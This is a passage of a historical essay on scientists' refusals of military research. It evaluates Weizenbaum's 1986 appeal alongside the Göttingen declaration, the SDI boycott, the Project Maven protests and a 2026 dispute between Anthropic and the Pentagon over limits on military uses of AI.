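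A researcher could conclude from this that the weapons were mostly a way to sell the program, and that taking the money was a way to get the Pentagon to fund good science. Weizenbaum would not have been persuaded, since a researcher's motive for accepting a grant does not change what the military does with the results. But the argument has some weight for anyone who judges by consequences. If DARPA's managers cared more about the science than about the pilot's associate, SCI might produce fewer weapons and more useful computing than the plan promised.

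Jacky, who wrote a chapter on SCI in 1987, later described computer scientists' defences of it as "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections". He openly opposed AI in weapons, so his verdict is better evidence of how bitter the dispute had become than of who was right.

Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher at the University of Texas, came closest to doing what Weizenbaum asked, and had begun long before the speech. He had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and took no military funding. He later explained that he did this mainly to show that someone could have a successful career in computer science without it.

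Refusing military work could harm a computer scientist's career. Finn and DuPont report that the organisers of a major computing conference denied CPSR space for a booth, and that some members lost opportunities because of the military's hold on research money. Computer scientists knew PARC as a place where they could escape the pressure to apply for DARPA grants, and a Boston group called High Technology Professionals for Peace looked for jobs outside the defence industry for people who wanted them. Weizenbaum's speech contains no practical advice about finding other work, which a junior programmer with a family might have needed more than courage.

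In *Computing, research, and war*, Beusmans and Wieckert (1989) of the University of California, Irvine, called for reflection and open debate, a much milder position than calling for refusal. They had developed an undergraduate course in 1987 on military applications of computing and their limits. They did not want a complete separation between computer science and military missions. They thought some people were justified in turning down military money, but they did not think responsible people had to.

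One of Beusmans and Wieckert's students said she or he had not realised how much advancing technology mattered to the military, and would now have to think seriously about "what I am willing and not willing to do". The German text of the speech ends with nearly the same question, which Beusmans and Wieckert left the student to answer. Even this modest programme met resistance. They found little money for such work and warned that people who pursued it had trouble finding jobs or getting promoted.

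### "Civilitary" computing in West Germany

West German critics had already published on military computing before Weizenbaum came to Karlsruhe, including a 1985 collection called *Militarisierte Informatik* ("militarised computer science"). They also had an organisation, FIfF, which Weizenbaum had helped found with the computer scientist Christiane Floyd. FIfF held its third annual conference in Berlin in October 1986, three months after the speech.

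Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a computer scientist from Bremen, gave a talk there on computing and the military. *Informatik und Militär* (Kreowski 1987), the version published in the conference volume, does not mention Weizenbaum. Kreowski had been writing on the subject since 1984, so the talk was not a reply to Weizenbaum's speech, but it started from much the same worry.

Kreowski began with a mock news report from around the year 2000. The computers on seven American battle stations in space report an attack, the president fires three nuclear missiles at targets near Moscow, and the Soviet Union fires back. Technicians had in fact been testing the stations' power supply, and a programming error had made the computers mistake the test for a threat. In a thousand-page report, investigators blame an unfortunate chain of circumstances and recommend measures to rule out human error. Kreowski was criticizing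 the habit of blaming people to avoid reconsidering the technology, which he thought had happened in 1986 after the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters.

The more original part of the talk concerned research that looked civilian. Only a rather small share of computer science worked directly for the military, Kreowski said, but the rest was no peaceful alternative. He called the whole field *zivilitärisch*, roughly "civilitary", and described how the line between the two halves had blurred:

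- Military projects such as the programming language Ada gradually lost their label, as people praised them as universal and used them for civilian jobs.
- The American military copied civilian projects such as Japan's fifth-generation computer, and could buy the civilian results if its own version failed.
- Researchers described work on robotics or image processing in harmless terms, although the military would almost certainly be the first to use any breakthrough.

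Weizenbaum had asserted that the military takes up whatever it can. Kreowski's account is stronger because it explains how this happens. He said that the military was the richest customer and the most willing to experiment, and that it would buy anything with even a vague prospect of being useful.

Kreowski also proposed a different remedy. He thought the only promising course was to remove the economic and social conditions that make wars possible. In the meantime, he wanted computer scientists to work out the "utopia of a disarmed computer science", whose results would be useless in war. He did not say what such results would be. If the military buys anything that looks even faintly promising, it is hard to imagine many of them, and his proposal has the same problem as Weizenbaum's burden of proof.

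What West German AI researchers thought of defence work is much harder to establish. Seising (2023), in *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, introduces a history project at the Deutsches Museum that asked, among other things, what the distinctions between basic, applied and military research had meant for the field. He describes its findings as the first pieces of a mosaic. West German universities had rejected AI for years before they accepted it as part of computer science and it became well funded. Researchers who had only just won that acceptance may not have wanted a public argument about weapons, but this is a guess. No answer to the speech from any of them has been found.

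### Weizenbaum and Haefner

Klaus Haefner, a professor in Bremen who was far more hopeful about computers than Weizenbaum, argued with him in a joint interview with the news magazine Der Spiegel (1987). They mostly argued about whether a machine can write a poem or learn what a child learns from being comforted by its mother.

When the talk turned to the military, they agreed more than usual. Haefner insisted, before Weizenbaum could, that the computer had begun as a solution to a military problem, the rapid calculation of ballistic trajectories. Weizenbaum said, admittedly exaggerating, that civilian applications were a by-product of military research. More than 25 years earlier, a colleague at Lockheed had shown him a tiny cassette for steering missiles, and it took almost 20 years for something like it to reach the shops in dictation machines. (In the speech he had described the opposite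 traffic, from peaceful research into weapons.)

Haefner spoke of the "madness" of SDI and said, in an amateur English translation of the interview, "Where it concerns the military complex, I agree with you." But he resisted Weizenbaum's generalisations, arguing that computers spread in factories and offices for other reasons, such as the ability of robots to work three shifts a day. His objection is a sensible limit on Weizenbaum's argument.

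Neither Haefner nor Weizenbaum talked about refusing to do the work. Haefner considered an agreement like the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arms, to slow the computerisation of everyday life until people had found new sources of meaning. He gave the idea up almost at once because he thought a democracy built on competition could not enforce it and most voters would not want it. Weizenbaum did not challenge this, although in Karlsruhe he had asked his listeners to believe in the impossible.

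### Later admirers

Weizenbaum's friend Fuchs-Kittowski believes that Weizenbaum's advocacy of disarmament influenced events in Leipzig in October 1989, when the conductor Kurt Masur and five others appealed for non-violence during the demonstrations against the East German government. Weizenbaum had impressed a young Leipzig theologian at a meeting of the World Council of Churches at MIT, and the theologian later supported Masur. This connection is weak evidence for the claim, and it has nothing to do with the Karlsruhe speech in particular.

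FIfF's journal reprinted the speech in 2021 with support from the GI's section on computing and society. In their introduction, Stefan Ullrich and Andrea Knaut wrote that the appeal had lost none of its relevance "25 years later", though 35 years had passed. They said the military AI Weizenbaum had warned against was now in use in weapons that combine image recognition with autonomous flight and are meant to kill precisely from a distance, with no visible perpetrator.

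They are right about the technology, and their point about image recognition fits what Weizenbaum had said about computer vision and missiles. They also say he called the promise of such weapons a collective delusion, but in the speech he uses "delusion" for individuals' belief that they are powerless. The killing in his example does have a perpetrator, because the pilot is still in the cockpit and gives the order himself.

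## How does the appeal compare with other refusals by scientists?

Scientists had been refusing military work for decades before Weizenbaum spoke in Karlsruhe, though most refused something much narrower than he did. They objected that a weapon was wrong or that it would not work. Some acted alone and others in groups of thousands, and it is often hard to say what they achieved.

### A mathematician and eighteen physicists

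Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, worked during the Second World War on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. After the war, a researcher at Boeing asked him for a wartime report to use in work on guided missiles. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his letter in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". In a history of such protests in Science for the People, Dan Grossman quotes Wiener's announcement that he did not expect to publish anything more that might "do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

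Wiener's objection was moral. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and he wanted no part in that. He admitted that Boeing could get the report with a little effort, so his refusal can't have delayed the missiles much. But he was prepared to keep his own ideas out of print because of what other people might do with them, which is further than most later objectors went.

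Attempts to organise a joint refusal failed in those years. According to Grossman, the pacifist A. J. Muste unsuccessfully called on leading scientists to stop working on atomic weapons. A 1954 call for a work stoppage in support of Robert Oppenheimer, whom the government had censured as a security risk, also failed. Prominent defence researchers such as Hans Bethe and Vannevar Bush opposed both calls.

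The best-known West German refusal was a response to Chancellor Konrad Adenauer. The scientists' federation VDW (2024) quotes him as saying on 5 April 1957 that tactical nuclear weapons were basically just a further development of artillery and that West German troops naturally had to have the newest types. A week later, eighteen physicists and chemists, including Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, answered him in the newspapers.

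The Göttingen declaration opened with a technical correction, stating that a tactical atomic bomb is as destructive as a normal one. The signers then said that their work made them responsible for its possible consequences, and advised West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind. Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957) wrote that, in any case, none of them would take part in making, testing or using such weapons.

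They also asked the government to promote peaceful atomic energy by every means. In *Protest der Physiker*, a critical history of the declaration, Lorenz (2011) argues that this request mixed concern for the public with professional self-interest. He quotes Otto Haxel, a signer who had said in 1952 that every uranium power station was inevitably a factory for nuclear explosives, and that no government would pass up the plutonium in a crisis. This is very close to Weizenbaum's claim that the military will take whatever it can use. If Haxel was right, refusing to build bombs while building reactors made little sense, and Weizenbaum was more consistent in wanting to get rid of both.

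Writers disagree about what the eighteen achieved. Steve Nadis wrote in Science for the People that their protest "completely killed the program". The Deutsche Physikalische Gesellschaft's *Physik und Verantwortung* (2007) says more cautiously that the debate they started contributed substantially to the government's decision to drop its plan. But Lorenz points out that West Germany had already renounced making nuclear weapons by 1957. Adenauer won that autumn's election with 50.2 percent of the vote, and in March 1958 the Bundestag approved nuclear-capable weapons for the army, with the Americans keeping control of the warheads. According to the magazine Ossietzky (2017), Germany ended up without nuclear weapons of its own but with a share in NATO's.

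The refusal is very unlikely to have decided the matter, because the West German army hoped to get its warheads from the United States and did not need West German physicists to build any. The signers had influence because they were famous and it was an election year, and a mass movement against "nuclear death" followed in 1958. Some of them had published a similar appeal in 1955, which attracted almost no attention.

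### Moving the laboratory

On 4 March 1969, during the Vietnam War, scientists and students at MIT stopped their research for a day to discuss the misuse of science. The organisers wanted to turn research away from weapons and towards social and environmental problems. Later that year, protesters focused on MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which later became the Draper Laboratory. MIT decided in 1970 to separate from the laboratory, which became fully independent in 1973.

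This was a limited victory, because the same laboratory continued the missile work next door to Weizenbaum's office after MIT stopped managing it. The separation also removed the work from the oversight of MIT's faculty, who might otherwise have voted on it.

Something similar happened at Stanford University, which founded the Stanford Research Institute in 1946 to take on military contracts and, as Finn and DuPont note, spun it off after student protests against the Vietnam War.

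Pentagon funding of universities fell after the protests, by 22 percent in real terms between 1969 and 1970 alone, according to Robert Krinsky in Science for the People. But Congress also contributed to the drop by passing the Mansfield Amendment in the same period. The amendment restricted Pentagon research to work with a specific military function, so the research that remained was more closely tied to weapons. President Carter then interpreted the amendment so broadly that it excluded almost nothing, and raised the universities' share by 30 percent in 1978.

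### The boycott of "Star Wars"

The closest parallel to Weizenbaum's appeal in his own time was the pledge against SDI, Reagan's missile defence project. Physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell began circulating it in the summer of 1985. The signers called the project "technically dubious and politically unwise". They said that a shield reliable enough to protect the American population from a Soviet first strike was not feasible in the foreseeable future. A more limited one, they argued, would speed up the arms race and make arms control harder. They also thought the project was a step towards the weapons and strategy most likely to set off a nuclear war. They promised to "not apply for or accept support from the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization", and hoped to persuade Congress and the public to oppose the project.

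Seth Shulman reported in Science for the People that more than 2,400 professors and 1,700 graduate students had signed by the end of 1985. Two years later, the American total was over 7,000 and the worldwide total was over 12,000, including about 3,000 in Japan. The signers included 57 percent of the faculty in the country's 20 highest-rated physics departments, and at least half the faculty in each of 112 science and engineering departments at 71 institutions.

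Weizenbaum told Shulman that he had never seen anything like the SDI boycott in scope or organisation, and that he was "very encouraged" to see his colleagues address military funding so responsibly. He evidently approved of it, even though he left SDI out of the Karlsruhe speech a few months later.

The boycott failed to stop the work. The SDI office said it had received 2,600 research proposals, and its spending at universities rose sharply in 1986, while the pledge was spreading. As in the hypothetical laboratory with ten posts and twelve applicants, there were still more than enough applicants. The MIT physicist Vera Kistiakowsky argued that a Pentagon left with second-rate scientists would get second-rate research. James Ionson, who ran the SDI office's research grants, reportedly replied that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". In any case, universities were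 due to get only 5 to 10 percent of the SDI budget.

The organisers had a better, political argument. Michael Weissman, one of the physicists who wrote the pledge, thought the Pentagon had offered universities money largely to advertise SDI, and that the boycott had instead produced a great deal of "negative advertising". The project's director, General James Abrahamson, conceded in an interview that the campaign was "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked to have many of the signers on his side. Later, in October 1987, an SDI spokesman still insisted that there had been "absolutely no impact".

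By then Congress was trying to cut $2 billion from the $5.7 billion Reagan wanted for 1988. Congressional aides told Nadis they could not separate the effect of the boycott from the effect of several damning technical reports. The pledge probably helped weaken support for SDI without depriving the project of the people it needed.

### One programme or a whole profession

Signing the SDI pledge was much easier than doing what Weizenbaum asked. A signer could keep an Air Force grant and did not have to think that weapons research was wrong. David Wright, who helped draft the pledge, doubted that it would have attracted such wide support if fewer scientists had agreed that SDI made no technical sense.

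This technical agreement was also a weakness. Noam Chomsky had warned about it in 1969, when physicists were attacking an earlier missile defence on mostly technical grounds. He thought the system might be even more dangerous if it worked, because politicians who felt safe from retaliation would have less reason for restraint. Andy Ruina, an engineer at Cornell, made a related point about SDI when he said that plenty of weapons do work, which is all the more reason to stay away from them. Ruina refused all Defense Department money, but he admitted that he still taught students who would go on to work at Boeing and General Dynamics.

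The organisers made little headway in industry and the government laboratories. A professor who turned down SDI money lost a possible grant, but for someone at a weapons laboratory, said Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories, a pledge not to work on SDI was "the same as saying you want to quit your job". He and more than 2,000 others at government and industry laboratories instead signed a letter to Congress that asked for a smaller programme and did not commit them to refusing anything. Weizenbaum asked a whole profession to refuse, including these laboratory employees, who had the most to lose.

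Even professors could face financial pressure not to refuse military money. Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT, wrote in Science for the People that the university had encouraged his department to seek Navy money for a teaching programme in biotechnology. After several hours of debate, most of the faculty present voted against it. At a second meeting, the chairman said that the administration would not look kindly on a refusal and that the department's budget would suffer. The faculty then voted to apply. The teaching programme was far less objectionable than the germ warfare work that Weizenbaum expected most medical people to refuse, but the episode shows how quickly a group can abandon a refusal when its budget is threatened.

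King also thought that hardly anyone would knowingly develop biological weapons, and that the military didn't recruit people that way. Instead, young scientists took military money for basic research, came to depend on it, and gradually let it influence what they studied. Weizenbaum's doctoral student with the kitten and the bear could have begun the same way. In 1985 Sarah Tasker, an MIT physics undergraduate working on lasers in the plasma physics laboratory, did what Weizenbaum hoped such a student would do. She realised that the very powerful lasers people there had begun to discuss could only be meant for weapons, and left the project.

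The Pentagon sometimes threatened its critics. Donald Hicks, who was in charge of its research contracts, said in 1986 that scientists were free to speak out and that he was "also free not to give the money". The Pentagon said he had been speaking hypothetically.

Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley, came nearest to Weizenbaum's position among the scientists of these years. He stopped teaching the standard courses for future physicists and engineers because most of the jobs open to them were connected with weapons, and he called on physicists everywhere to withdraw their services gradually and together. He said most of his colleagues found this strange or perhaps just uninteresting. The narrower pledge, by contrast, drew 7,000 signatures, and the difference is discouraging for anyone who hopes to move a whole profession.

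### Google and Project Maven

The best-known refusal in computing came in 2018, ten years after Weizenbaum's death. Google had a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. The protest concerned computer vision, the research Weizenbaum had singled out in Karlsruhe, but no link between the protest and his speech is known.

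In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. It then published principles in which it promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. But it said it would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as training and cybersecurity.

The employees got what they had asked for, but other contractors continued the work on Maven. The main one was the data company Palantir, which in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven system. This is a clear example of the replaceability objection, that someone else will do the work. The employees might answer that they had promised only to keep their own company out of it, which they did for a while.

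Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. The company argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together to protect national security. By July the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

A dispute in February 2026 again tested how easily those who refuse can be replaced. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which was already supplying them for classified work, would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It said such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. It objected to the weapons largely on the grounds that current AI was too unreliable, an argument much like the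 one members of CPSR had made about SCI in 1984. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its own models for classified work and said the agreement contained similar limits.

The Pentagon therefore found another supplier almost at once. Whether it gave up anything depends on how firmly OpenAI's limits bind it. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter urging their companies to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic, so this was partly a protest by staff, as in 2018. But nobody in the dispute was asking for what Weizenbaum wanted. Anthropic was willing to do most military work. A ban on fully autonomous weapons might have ruled out the pilot's standing order in Weizenbaum's speech, but it would have allowed the rest of the pilot's associate.

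### A Weizenbaum oath

In 2020, the computer scientist Ina Schieferdecker proposed a professional oath inspired by Weizenbaum in a text on responsible software engineering. Two years later, Andrea Knaut and Stefan Ullrich took up the idea in FIfF's journal, in their introduction to a reprint of Weizenbaum's 1972 essay *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*. They connected the oath with that essay, so the oath is not evidence that the Karlsruhe speech had any influence.

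Knaut and Ullrich thought that putting such an oath into practice would take a willingness to reject some software from the start, as well as design rules and test criteria. People who took the oath would ask whether anyone needs a system and whether it is good before asking how to make it safe or whether it will work. That puts the moral question ahead of the technical one, as Weizenbaum did and the SDI pledge did not. An oath could also, in principle, reach a whole profession, but programmers, unlike doctors, do not need a licence to practise, so nobody could strike them off for breaking it.
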